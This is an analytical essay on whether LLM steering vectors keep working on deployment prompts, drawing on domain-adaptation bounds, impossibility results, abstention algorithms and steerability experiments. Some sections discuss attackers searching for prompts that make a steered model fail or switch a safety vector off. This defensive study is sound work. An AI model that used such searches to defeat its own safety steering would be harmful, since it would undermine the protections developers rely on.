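The divergence, unlike λ*, needs no right answers. Ben-David and colleagues show that measuring it amounts to training a classifier to tell the two distributions apart. For steering, a developer could run the unsteered model on equal numbers of training and deployment prompts, record the activations at the steered layer, and train a linear classifier to guess which set each one came from. If it guesses wrong on a share err of fresh activations, the estimate is

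d = 2(1 − 2·err)

| Classifier's error | Estimated divergence | Amount added to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 25% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Suppose a steering vector fails on 10% of training prompts. If a classifier trained to tell training prompts from deployment prompts has an error of 45%, the bound puts the vector's deployment error at no more than 20% plus λ*. If the classifier's error is 5%, the bound is 100% plus λ*, which rules nothing out. Steering vectors are usually built from multiple-choice questions and used on chat messages. A classifier should have little trouble telling these apart, so the bound will tend to be uninformative for such vectors.

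This estimate is a proxy for the HΔH-divergence. It will be too high if the classifier uses something that no steering vector responds to, such as the lettered options. It can be too low because the theorem concerns disagreements between two rules, which a single linear classifier can miss. Suppose training activations sit at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and deployment activations at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. No straight line separates training from deployment activations with less than 25% error, so the estimate is 1. But the rules "first number positive" and "second number positive" agree on every training activation and disagree on every deployment activation, so the HΔH-divergence for linear rules is 2.

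Finding the best linear classifier is also computationally intractable in general. The 2007 paper uses an approximate one instead, and states that the result is therefore not a valid upper bound on the error.

A developer could better estimate a steering vector's error on deployment prompts by comparing steered models with each other. In *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020) estimate a model's error without labels from its largest disagreement with any of a set of "check models", which they train to work on both distributions. They prove that this estimate is off by at most the error of the worst check model. For steering, the check models could be the same language model with vectors computed from other datasets. If the largest disagreement on deployment prompts is 30%, and no check vector errs on more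 than 5% of them, the true error is between 25% and 35%. The developer has to assume the 5% figure, because vectors that all fail on the same prompts will agree with each other as well as accurate ones do.

### How many prompts the estimate needs

The theorem also charges for estimating the divergence from a finite sample, and the charge depends on how flexible the class is. The standard measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can split in every possible way. For linear classifiers in n dimensions it is n + 1, hence 4,097 for the activations of Llama 2 7B. With m prompts from each distribution and a class of VC dimension D, the true divergence exceeds the estimate, with probability at least 1 − δ, by no more than

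4√((2D ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

With 250 prompts from each side and 95% confidence, this term comes to 4√((2 × 4,097 × 6.21 + 3.69)/250), or about 57. The divergence itself cannot exceed 2. Reducing the term to 2 would take about 450,000 prompts from each side, and reducing it to 0.2 would take about 61 million.

The absurd figure reflects a real problem, which is that a linear classifier in 4,096 dimensions can perfectly separate almost any two sets of 250 activations, even if both came from the same distribution. The theorem's estimate uses the classifier's error on the activations it was trained on, so it would almost always be 2. Measuring the error on new activations, as above, avoids this problem, but it shows only how well one classifier separates the distributions, and another might separate them better.

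Steered models may form a much smaller class than linear classifiers do. Suppose that the later layers produce the behaviour whenever a linear score w·a is above some cut-off. Steering shifts every prompt's score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the cut-off. Every vector in 4,096 dimensions then only moves one threshold along a fixed direction, so the class has VC dimension 1. The sample-size term for 250 prompts falls to 4√((2 × 6.21 + 3.69)/250), or about 1. That is still half of the maximum, but 10,000 logged prompts would reduce it to 0.19.

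In this simple case, two steered models disagree exactly on the prompts whose scores lie between their cut-offs. To see the divergence, the developer would plot the scores of training and deployment prompts and look for the interval where the share of training prompts differs most from the share of deployment prompts.

The later layers of a real model are not linear, and the VC dimension of the resulting class is unknown. The number of entries in v, 4,096, doesn't determine it, because a class can have a larger VC dimension than its number of parameters. Redko and colleagues give the example of a sine wave with adjustable frequency, which has one parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

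### Are the bounds too loose to be useful?

Zhu and colleagues say that bounds based on the VC dimension grow with the number of parameters and often become trivial for modern language models. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) similarly says that bounds which must hold for every rule in a class can be valid but numerically loose. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so the network's billions of parameters don't count towards the complexity of the class, but a penalty of 57 is still too large for the bound to be useful.

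The bounds looked loose from the beginning. The 2007 paper tested the terms of its bound on a program that labels words as nouns, verbs and so on. The program learned from financial news and then labeled biomedical abstracts. The paper compared three representations of the words: the original three million features, a random compression of them, and one produced by structural correspondence learning, which looks for features that behave alike in both kinds of text.

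| Representation | Training loss | Estimated divergence | Error on biomedical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.003 | 1.796 | 25.3% |
| Random compression | 0.254 | 0.223 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.07 | 0.211 | 21.6% |

With the original features, half of the divergence alone brings the bound on the error to at least 90%, but the program got only a quarter of the labels wrong. A developer who relied on the bound would have rejected a program that worked fairly well.

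Better mathematics won't remove this looseness entirely. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (Awasthi, Cortes and Mohri, 2023) studies a related bound whose divergence is the largest amount by which any rule's deployment error exceeds its training error. It proves that some rule in the class comes arbitrarily close to the bound, apart from sampling terms. So the bound is loose for a typical rule because it must also hold for the worst one. A developer cares about one vector, and could reasonably compare it only with vectors of similar direction and length. The paper calls a divergence restricted to a smaller set of rules like this a local discrepancy, which is never larger than the full version and may be much smaller.

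The bounds predict error poorly, but their separate terms help identify which part of a method needs work. In the table, random compression and structural correspondence learning have almost the same divergence, and the training loss accounts for the gap between their errors. The original features have the lowest training loss of the three, but their divergence correctly indicates that this low loss may not carry over to the target domain.

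Chuang and colleagues construct a case in which the training error and the divergence are both zero but the deployment error is 100%, because λ* is 1. Their network maps two-dimensional points to a line. A flexible enough map can make the training and deployment points overlap perfectly on that line while putting every deployment point on top of training points with the opposite label. Any rule that classifies the training points on the line correctly then misclassifies the deployment points. Something similar could happen at the steered layer. If the activations no longer encode whether the user is a nurse or a member of the public, no classifier can tell the two groups apart, and a low divergence will be a bad sign because it results from this loss of information.

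Their experiments also support the theoretical concern that more flexible classes can generalize worse to a new distribution. When they added layers to the part of the network that represents the inputs, the error on the new distribution fell and then rose. On one pair of digit datasets, it ended 19.8% above its lowest value. The error on the original distribution depended far less on the network's size. These were image and review classifiers, so the result is only suggestive for steering, but it is consistent with the earlier example, in which an affine map did worse than a constant vector once both distributions moved.

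A high error on held-out training questions means that the steering vector works poorly even on the training distribution. The sycophancy vector that slightly lowered sycophancy on Llama 2 13B Chat is an example. If that error is low but the divergence is high, the training prompts don't resemble the deployment prompts, and the obvious next step is to write contrastive pairs from logged traffic. If both are low and the vector still fails, a large λ* is the likely cause, though the linear classifier may also have missed a difference that matters.

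The developer can test whether λ* is small by searching for a single vector that works on labelled prompts of both kinds. Finding one shows that λ* is small, up to sampling error. A failed search is much weaker evidence that λ* is large, because the search may have missed a vector that works.

### Testing on labelled deployment prompts

Anyone who can estimate the divergence already has a supply of deployment prompts. Labelling some of them gives a far better answer than any of the calculations above. For a vector chosen in advance, the bound for finite classes in Kouw and Loog reduces to Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate on n labelled prompts is within

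√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true rate. For 1,000 prompts and 95% confidence, that is 4.3 percentage points either way. For 250 prompts it is 8.6 points. The formula contains no divergence, no λ* and no VC dimension, and it works equally well for a vector with 4,096 entries and for a complete retraining of the model.

The developer must choose the vector before looking at the test prompts. Someone who tries ten strengths at each of 32 layers and keeps the best combination has tested 320 rules. Kouw and Loog's bound then adds ln 320 to ln(2/δ), and the margin for 1,000 prompts grows from 4.3 to 6.9 points. Choosing the combination on one set of prompts and testing it on another avoids this modest increase. If the judge misjudges 3% of responses, the measured error rate can be off by another three points.

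Zhu and colleagues apply this approach to models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. Their main theorem requires no labelled deployment data, but it holds only if deployment matches training, and its guarantee weakens with every bit needed to describe what the model learned. They had to compress each trained update to between about 3,400 and 8,000 bits. With hundreds of thousands of training problems or more in each domain, the guaranteed accuracy came within 6 to 11 points of the measured accuracy.

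The same theorem would give no useful guarantee for an ordinary steering vector. Storing its 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits, and with 250 training prompts the theorem would subtract at least 9.5 from an accuracy of at most 1. Reducing that penalty to 0.1 would take about 2.3 million prompts.

Zhu and colleagues prove a second theorem for new distributions, using labelled prompts from the new distribution. If the developer fixed the model beforehand, the bound has no penalty for the model's description, only a Hoeffding-type margin. They used 4,096 problems with 64 answers to each, which gives a margin of about 2.4 points. They tested models trained in each of four domains on the other three. All twelve guarantees were informative, and nine exceeded the original model's accuracy. The guarantees ranged from 25.9 points above that accuracy, for a model trained on mathematics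 and tested on general-knowledge questions, to 4 points below it, for a model trained on database queries and tested on mathematics. The theorem doesn't depend on how the developer changed the model, so it should also apply to a steered model if a reliable judge replaces the program that checks answers.

A developer can also use labelled deployment prompts to compute the vector, since a difference in means is an average and its pairs can be weighted. In the bound of Awasthi and colleagues, the divergence counts in proportion to the total weight on training examples, while uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. Suppose a developer has 1,000 original training pairs and 100 pairs written from deployment prompts. Weighting all pairs equally gives an effective sample size of 1,100, but the bound then includes 91% of the divergence. Using only the deployment pairs removes the divergence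 but reduces the sample size to 100. If each group gets half of the total weight, the bound includes half of the divergence and the effective sample size is about 364. The larger the divergence, the more weight the deployment pairs should get. Prompts used to compute the vector can't also be used to test it.

The guarantee from a test covers only the distribution that the test prompts came from. Before launch there is no deployment traffic to sample, and prompts written by testers may differ from what users will send. After launch, users change what they ask. The margin also applies to an average over all prompts, and a vector can have a good average while always failing on one rare kind of prompt. If that kind makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none.

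## Rare and adversarial inputs in theory: impossibility results and guarantees that allow abstention

Suppose 99.9% of deployment prompts are ordinary, and the steered model gets 2% of them wrong. The other 0.1% are in Swahili, which appears in none of the contrastive pairs, and the model gets all of them wrong. The overall error rate is 0.999 × 2% + 0.1%, or about 2.1%. A random test of 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) of containing no Swahili.

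A test that contains a Swahili prompt probably won't reveal the problem either, because it adds only one failure to the 20 or so that the developer expects anyway. Testing Swahili separately takes far fewer prompts, since ten failures on ten prompts would reveal the problem. But developers can only do this for contexts they think of. At a million prompts a day, this one context produces 1,000 failures.

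### How far a low training error carries over

Suppose that no set of prompts is more than r times as probable in deployment as in training, and that the right answer to each prompt stays the same. The prompts on which a steered model fails are one such set, so

e_deploy(v) ≤ r · e_train(v)

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, call a bounded ratio arguably the most studied case of covariate shift. With r = 100, a training error of 0.1% allows a deployment error of 10%, and a training error of 1% allows any deployment error. The error does rise by the full factor of 100 if every failure concerns one topic that makes up 0.01% of training prompts and 1% of deployment prompts.

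Confirming a very low training error also takes many held-out prompts. Guaranteeing a deployment error of at most 5% with r = 100 requires a training error of at most 0.05%, and showing that with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 held-out prompts with no failures. Even a perfect score on the 50 held-out questions that Panickssery and colleagues used would be consistent with a training error of up to 5.8%.

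If a set of prompts has zero probability in training but not in deployment, no finite r bounds the ratio of deployment to training probability. A developer can still bound the average error by setting aside the prompts whose ratio exceeds some chosen r and adding their share of deployment to the bound. In the example, Swahili adds at most 0.1 percentage points, but the bound allows an error rate of 100% for people who write in Swahili.

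An infinite ratio doesn't always prevent transfer. Kpotufe and Martinet assume that the probability of each answer changes smoothly from one input to the next, so nearby training examples are informative. Suppose that the training inputs fill a cube and the deployment inputs lie on a flat slice through it. The slice has zero probability in training, and linear rules can easily tell the two distributions apart. But every deployment input has training examples close to it, so learning still transfers. If the training inputs instead lie on the slice and the deployment inputs fill the cube, labelled training data is almost useless.

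Steering vectors are usually built from a narrow set of two-option questions and then used on the much wider range of things people type, which is the unfavourable direction for transfer. Kpotufe and Martinet's analysis applies only loosely here, because it covers classifiers that learn each region from nearby examples, while a steering vector applies the same shift everywhere.

### Why a better algorithm can't close the gap

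*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that, in general, no algorithm can use unlabelled deployment prompts to do better than these bounds. The paper considers three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence and a small joint error λ*. A small divergence and a small λ* are together enough to guarantee successful adaptation, by the HΔH bound, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

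In round numbers, their construction for covariate shift with a small λ* spreads training inputs evenly between 0 and 100. The right answer is "yes" below 97, "no" from 97 to 99, and "yes" above 99. The learner must choose a cut-off and answer "yes" below it. Deployment inputs all lie between 99 and 100, but none exactly matches a training input, so the right answers in deployment could be all "yes" or all "no".

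| Cut-off | Training error | Deployment error if the answers are "yes" | Deployment error if the answers are "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 1% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 100% |

In both possible worlds, some cut-off has a total error of at most 2%, so λ* is small. Covariate shift also holds, since no input ever has two right answers. But an algorithm receives the same labelled training inputs and the same unlabelled deployment inputs in both worlds, so its answers can't depend on which world it is in. Any answer it gives on a deployment input is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its deployment error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, however large the samples are.

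The same example shows why reweighting is risky. Ordinary training picks the cut-off at 97, because it has the lower training error. Giving more weight to the training examples near the deployment inputs moves the cut-off to 100, which gets every deployment input right if the answers are "yes" and every one wrong if they are "no". A developer who weights contrastive pairs towards the deployment prompts takes the same risk, though it is a reasonable one when similar prompts tend to have similar right answers.

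The invented two-number model from earlier can illustrate the theorem for steering, though it proves nothing about real models. Suppose the later layers produce a refusal to an English request whenever the first number in the activation is above 1.5, and to a Swahili request whenever the second number is above 2.5. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1) then have the same effect on every English prompt. If some Swahili requests start with a second number of 2, adding (3, 1) makes the model refuse them and adding (3, −1) makes it answer them. Suppose also that both vectors get every English prompt right. Then (3, 1) is perfect in both languages if the Swahili requests are all harmful, and (3, −1) is if they are all harmless. λ* is zero in either case, but the English pairs provide no evidence about which vector to use. The difference in means gives (3, 1) because of how the English texts in the pairs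 happened to differ.

The construction for covariate shift with a small divergence is simpler. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 2,000, with the odd ones used in training and the even ones in deployment. The right answer for every odd input is "no". Any interval contains almost equal shares of the two distributions, so the divergence for cut-off rules is at most 0.002. The right answers for the even inputs could be all "no" or all "yes", and the algorithm again gets the same data in either case. If they are all "yes", λ* is close to 100%, because any cut-off that gets more deployment inputs right gets about as many more training inputs wrong.

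The hospital example fits this pattern if the activations at the steered layer barely reflect the system prompt. Covariate shift holds because the system prompt makes every hospital prompt distinct. The divergence is also small, but the right answers differ.

Covariate shift is a very weak assumption for text. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 sequences of 20 tokens, so deployment prompts will rarely repeat a training prompt exactly. Ben-David and colleagues point out that when no input occurs in both samples, any pattern of labels is consistent with covariate shift. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) makes much stronger assumptions about how the two distributions are related, and also assumes that a small class contains a perfect rule for deployment. Even under these assumptions, the total number of examples needed grows without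 limit as the set of possible inputs grows. Most of those examples can be unlabelled deployment inputs, though, and a developer with logs may have many of them.

### What the training data leaves open

Missing support leads to the same conclusion without any special construction. If two deployment worlds differ only in the right answers on prompts with zero training probability, every possible training sample is equally likely in both worlds, so no amount of training data can distinguish them.

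The construction by Chuang and colleagues showed that matching the distributions doesn't solve this problem. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives another small example.

These are worst-case results. Every algorithm fails on some deployment, but real deployments may be much easier. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text and may well represent refusal similarly across languages. The theorems imply that a developer needs evidence of this similarity from outside the contrastive pairs, such as a test in Swahili or a study of the model's representations. Zhao points out that generalizing to a new distribution always depends on some assumed relation between training and deployment, and that one option is to detect unfamiliar inputs and send them to a human or a safer fallback.

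### When an attacker chooses the prompt

An attacker can search for a prompt that makes a steered model fail, then send it repeatedly, which raises the error rate on the attacker's traffic to 100%. If the model fails on 2.1% of ordinary prompts, someone who tries 100 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one failure. Reducing the average error to 0.1% raises the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of success from about 140 to about 3,000, which a program can easily make. A low average error therefore slows the attacker down but doesn't limit the damage, which depends on whether a failing prompt exists and how hard it is to find.

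Much of the research on adversarial inputs assumes that the attacker can only change an ordinary input slightly. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) let an attacker who knows the training data, the classifier and the learning algorithm choose any inputs at all. No classifier that must answer every input can have a useful guarantee against such an attacker, so theirs may abstain. The learning algorithm receives the whole batch of test inputs, without labels, before it classifies or abstains on any of them.

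A one-dimensional example shows why the batch is necessary. Suppose the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" outside it, and every training example is a "no". The interval then lies in a gap between neighbouring training inputs, but the algorithm can't tell which gap. Abstaining in every gap would mean abstaining almost everywhere. With the batch, the algorithm can abstain only in gaps that contain more than, for example, ten test inputs, and answer "no" elsewhere. It then makes at most ten errors. If an attacker who knows where the interval is puts more than ten test inputs in it, the algorithm abstains on them.

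The general algorithm, Rejectron, works as follows:

1. Choose a rule h from the class that makes no errors on the labelled training examples.
2. Look for another rule c in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, counting only inputs not yet set aside.
3. If there is such a rule, abstain wherever c and h disagree, and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

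Each round sets aside more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the remaining test inputs. Otherwise the correct rule, which belongs to the class by assumption and agrees with h on the training examples, would qualify as c, and the algorithm would have continued. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, which implies that it rarely abstains on new inputs of the same kind.

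With n training examples, n test inputs and a class of VC dimension D, the theorem sets

ε = √(2D log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier gets at most a share ε of the batch wrong, whatever the attacker put in it. It would also abstain on at most a share ε of ordinary inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that √(D/n) is the best possible rate, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving ε therefore takes about four times as many examples, compared with about twice as many in ordinary learning without a shift, where the rate is roughly D/n.

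They tested a simplified version on handwritten letters. The training set had 56,000 images of eight lowercase letters. For the attack, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 nearly identical versions of it, each with one pixel slightly changed. The test set was half these images and half ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that abstains without using the test batch, had an error rate of 77% on this test set, compared with 0.8% under a natural shift to capital letters. The simplified algorithm trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, as a developer would to estimate the divergence, and abstained on images that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and abstained on few ordinary letters in both tests.

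### Applying the theorem to steering vectors

In principle, a developer could run Rejectron on steering vectors. Given a refusal vector v that works on the training prompts, step 2 would search for another vector that produces the same refusals on those prompts but different ones on many deployment prompts. The developer would then stop trusting v on prompts where the two vectors disagree. In the two-number example, the search would find (3, −1), and the developer would set the Swahili requests aside.

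The number of prompts required depends heavily on D, the VC dimension of steered models, which is unknown. If steering only moves a threshold (D = 1), reaching an ε of 10% takes about 2,550 training prompts and as many deployment prompts. If D is 4,097, as for linear classifiers on the activations, it takes about 21 million of each. A typical steering vector is built from a few hundred pairs, which is too few even for D = 1.

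The developer also has to choose the right class of rules. Suppose the developer assumes a single threshold, but the real model writes gibberish when the score is very high. Every threshold rule that fits the training prompts would agree with v about extreme scores, so the algorithm would never abstain on them. The algorithm protects only against mistakes that some rule in the class would avoid.

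The theorem also assumes that some rule in the class is never wrong. For most behaviours, there is probably no steering vector that is right on every prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if the best rule can be wrong on up to a share η of each distribution, no algorithm can guarantee that the error rate in deployment and the abstention rate on training inputs are both below √(η/8). For η = 2%, this bound is 5%.

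Step 2 is a further obstacle because the theorem assumes a procedure that finds the best rule in the class, and nobody has one for steering vectors. One could search for a disagreeing vector by gradient descent, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that none exists.

Even if all the assumptions held, the classifier's abstention rate could be higher in deployment than on training inputs by as much as the total variation distance between the two distributions. For a vector built from two-option questions and used on chat messages, this distance is close to 1, so the classifier could abstain on every message without violating the theorem's guarantee.

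Finally, a chatbot can't wait for a batch of messages before answering each one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the algorithm afterward, for example once a day, and having people inspect what it flags. For steering, this would help the developer discover a new attack, but only after the model had answered the first day's prompts.

### Accepting or rejecting a whole deployment

A developer who can't decide prompt by prompt might make one decision about the entire deployment. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, study algorithms that receive labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, then either reject the deployment or return a classifier. With high probability, any classifier the algorithm returns must have deployment error at most ε. The algorithm must also return a classifier, with high probability, if the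 training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. Without this condition, an algorithm could satisfy the definition by always rejecting.

One of their methods compares moments, which are averages of products of coordinates, such as means and covariances. If the moments up to some degree differ too much between training and deployment, the algorithm rejects. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and classifies inputs by the polynomial's sign.

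Moments are enough because the squared difference between two polynomials is a polynomial, so its average depends only on the moments of the inputs. Two polynomials that nearly agree on training inputs therefore also nearly agree on deployment inputs with similar moments. The argument extends to any rule that lies between two polynomials whose average squared gap is small on the training distribution. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) relaxes this condition to a small average absolute gap.

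If no rule is perfect, the error guarantee becomes a constant times λ*, plus ε. Klivans and colleagues prove that some dependence on λ* is unavoidable, so the test can't detect concept shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. The HΔH bound already yields such a test, with an error of 2λ* + ε, but every known way to compute its divergence takes exponential time, even for linear classifiers. The newer tests are much faster for some classes. For linear classifiers with normally distributed training inputs in d dimensions, their running time is d raised to a power that grows only with log(1/ε).

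That is still a lot of computation when d is 4,096, because activations with that many dimensions have about 12 trillion moments of degree up to four. The guarantees for classification also need a well-behaved training distribution, such as a normal one, and there is no reason to expect activations from a few hundred contrastive prompts to be distributed this way.

In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to neural networks with numerical outputs. They make milder assumptions about the training inputs, which must either be bounded and meet a further condition on their moments, or have tails that fall off fast enough. They assume nothing about the deployment inputs, but they need a limit on how large the deployment labels can get, and they prove that such a limit is necessary. The running time is polynomial for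 networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and bounded training inputs.

The running time grows very quickly for deeper and more general networks. With k neurons in the first hidden layer and t layers of weights, it includes a factor of 2 raised to a power of roughly k√k · 2^(t−1)/ε. This power is about 5 million for k = 4,096, t = 2 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The theorem covers plain feed-forward networks of fixed depth, so it doesn't apply to a 32-layer transformer.

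A developer could apply the idea without the proof by comparing the means and covariances of activations on training prompts with those on logged prompts, and withholding the vector if they differ too much. This would catch some bad deployments but also reject many good ones, because a new system prompt can shift all the activations without changing the vector's effect.

The first algorithms of this type had the same weakness and could reject a deployment because of a tiny shift. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) describes tests that accept small shifts. Such a test can run a classifier that abstains on individual inputs over the deployment sample and reject the deployment if the classifier abstains too often. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) treats rejecting whole deployments and abstaining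 on individual inputs as equivalent models of learning.

Like a test on labelled prompts, the certificate covers only the average error on the distribution the sample came from. An accepted vector could still fail on every Swahili prompt if such prompts are rare, and an attacker can wait until the developer has accepted the deployment before sending prompts from a different distribution.

### What a steered model could do when it abstains

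In these theorems, abstaining never counts as an error. But a chatbot still has to do something with the prompt, and the theorems don't cover that step. The developer could leave the model unsteered on that prompt, make it refuse, or pass the prompt to a person.

Leaving the model unsteered is sensible when the vector only improves the style or reduces flattery, since the user still gets the model's normal answer. It is dangerous when the vector is meant to stop harmful answers, because an attacker could write a strange prompt to switch the vector off. If a hospital uses a vector to make its model refuse less, the unsteered model is the more cautious one, so falling back to it loses some usefulness but adds little risk. Anyone designing a gate that turns steering on and off depending on the input has to make this choice.

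Refusing protects better against attackers, but it can harm people with legitimate requests. Someone who asks in Swahili what to do about an accidental overdose needs an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a classifier may abstain at different rates for different groups, and that the option to abstain may give designers an excuse not to collect representative data. They recommend more diverse training data, which for steering would mean writing pairs in Swahili.

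Passing prompts to human reviewers works only on a small scale. If a service with a million prompts a day abstains on 5% of them, and each takes three minutes to review, the service needs more than 300 full-time reviewers. An attacker could also flood the review queue and delay answers for other users.

All three options are harder to apply in a conversation, because the theorems treat each input as a separate item that exists before the classifier acts on it. In a chat, the steered model's replies influence what the user writes next, and every token the model generates becomes part of its later input. A prompt can look familiar at the start but lead to unfamiliar activations 200 tokens later, when the user has already read half the answer.

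## Experiments that change the prompt or bias the training pairs

Before 2024, researchers had mostly tested steering vectors on prompts like those the vectors came from, and mostly reported averages. Tan and colleagues ran the first systematic study of how changing the prompt affects steering and how much the effect varies across inputs. They used two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b, and 40 datasets of two-option questions, most of them about a single trait or belief (such as seeking power, liking science, or subscribing to utilitarianism). For each dataset, they used contrastive activation addition to compute a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%.

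### Applying a vector under a different prompt

To create a shift, they inserted a short instruction that told the model to have the trait or not. In the dataset about being observed, for example, the instruction was "You believe you are not being watched by humans" or the opposite. It either replaced the system prompt or went before the user's question. In two of the four tests, they extracted the vector from plain prompts and tested it on prompts whose user message encouraged or discouraged the trait. In the other two, they extracted it from prompts whose system prompt encouraged or discouraged the trait and tested it on prompts whose user message did the opposite.

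A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For each question, Tan and colleagues measured

m = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

where y⁺ is the answer that shows the behaviour and y⁻ is the other answer. When m is 0 the two answers are equally likely, and when m is 2 the model prefers y⁺ with 88% probability. They averaged m over the test questions at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is the steerability, s. A negative slope means that the vector produces the opposite of the intended change.

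To measure transfer, they compared the old vector with one computed from the new prompts:

relative steerability = s(v from training prompts, tested on deployment prompts) / s(v from deployment prompts, tested on deployment prompts)

If the old vector has a slope of 0.9 on the new prompts and a vector made for those prompts has a slope of 1.2, the relative steerability is 0.9/1.2, or 0.75. If the second slope is close to zero, even a vector made for the new prompts does almost nothing, so the change of prompt doesn't explain why steering fails. Tan and colleagues left out cases where the second slope was below 0.25, because the ratio would have been mostly noise.

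| Rank correlation between | Llama-2-7b | Qwen-1.5-14b |
|---|---|---|
| Steerability under the training prompt and under a changed prompt | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| Variance of steerability across inputs, under the same two conditions | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gap in unsteered behaviour and relative steerability | −0.26 | −0.46 |
| Gap in unsteered behaviour and cosine similarity of the two vectors | −0.63 | −0.86 |

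A correlation of 0.89 means that the datasets kept nearly the same order, so a vector that worked well under its own prompt usually also worked comparatively well under another. The correlation doesn't show whether the vectors kept their strength, because it would be 1 even if every slope had halved. Steerability fell on average, particularly on Qwen, and a few datasets did much worse than their original slope would suggest.

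The third row covers a way to predict transfer that takes little compute. Tan and colleagues compared the unsteered model's average m under the two prompts and found that vectors transferred somewhat better when the averages were close. This gap resembles a divergence measured with a single rule, the unsteered model. The HΔH-divergence uses the pair of rules that gives the largest difference, so a single rule can be expected to miss a lot. The correlation is also a problem for developers, who often want a behaviour that the model doesn't normally show. Tan and colleagues expect vectors to generalize less well in those cases.

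The gap in behaviour predicted the direction of the new vector much better than it predicted whether the old one still worked. This is possible because most of a vector may have no effect on the later layers. In the invented model from earlier, only the first number in the activation matters. The vectors (3, 1) and (3, −9) are perpendicular, but both add 3 to that number, so they have exactly the same effect on behaviour. A low cosine similarity between the training vector and a deployment vector is therefore a reason to test whether the training vector still works, but it doesn't prove that the vector fails.

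This was a mild test of transfer, because the questions, answer format and letters stayed the same and every prompt in a given setting contained the same extra instruction. A constant vector works just as well after a shift that moves both sides by the same amount, and adding the same instruction to every prompt probably produces a good deal of that kind of shift. A classifier could also detect the instruction easily, so the estimated divergence would be close to its maximum and the bound would rule nothing out, even though most of the vectors that worked under the original prompt still worked.

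Real users send messages without lettered options, often after a long conversation, and they rarely state the trait the developer is trying to control. Tan and colleagues chose multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to score objectively, and they cited earlier work that found these answers generally agreed with free-text responses. Their correlations show how steering vectors perform when an instruction is added to the prompt, which is a small part of what changes in deployment.

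### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

Tan and colleagues found the more serious problem without changing the prompt. When they computed the slope for each question separately, it varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half of the held-out questions were anti-steerable, meaning their slope was negative. Some of the least steerable datasets had two separate clusters of questions, one of which could have negative slopes.

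The answer tokens explained part of the variance in steerability. Each option was labelled A or B, and in many datasets the options were "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced the training pairs so that each token stood for the behaviour equally often, but steerability still depended on the token. For one corrigibility dataset, the vector worked better when B was the corrigible answer, while for a self-awareness dataset it worked better when A was the self-aware answer. Across datasets, models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No". These biases explained a large part of the variance in some datasets, but in others most of it remained unexplained.

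The answer letter can produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each unit of α raises m by 0.3 through the vector's effect on the behaviour, and also raises the score of B relative to A by 1, whatever the question. The slope is then 1.3 when B shows the behaviour and −0.7 when A does. If the questions are split evenly between the two cases, the average slope is 0.3, so the vector seems to work a little, but the half where A shows the behaviour are anti-steerable and form their own cluster.

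Balancing removes a letter from the average only if its contributions are equal and opposite. For example, if pairs in which B shows the behaviour add 1 along some "letter" direction, and pairs in which A shows it subtract only 0.6, the balanced average still contains 0.2. The bias could survive in this way, though the experiments don't establish the mechanism. Correcting the model's general preference for one letter wouldn't help, because that changes m without changing its slope.

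The training and test questions came from the same distribution, so anti-steerable questions like these correspond to training error in the bound rather than a failure of transfer. The match isn't exact, because an answer can move the wrong way and still be right. If no vector does well on the training distribution, the hypothesis class is too limited. The joint error can't be low either, because it includes the training error, and new deployment data can't fix this limitation.

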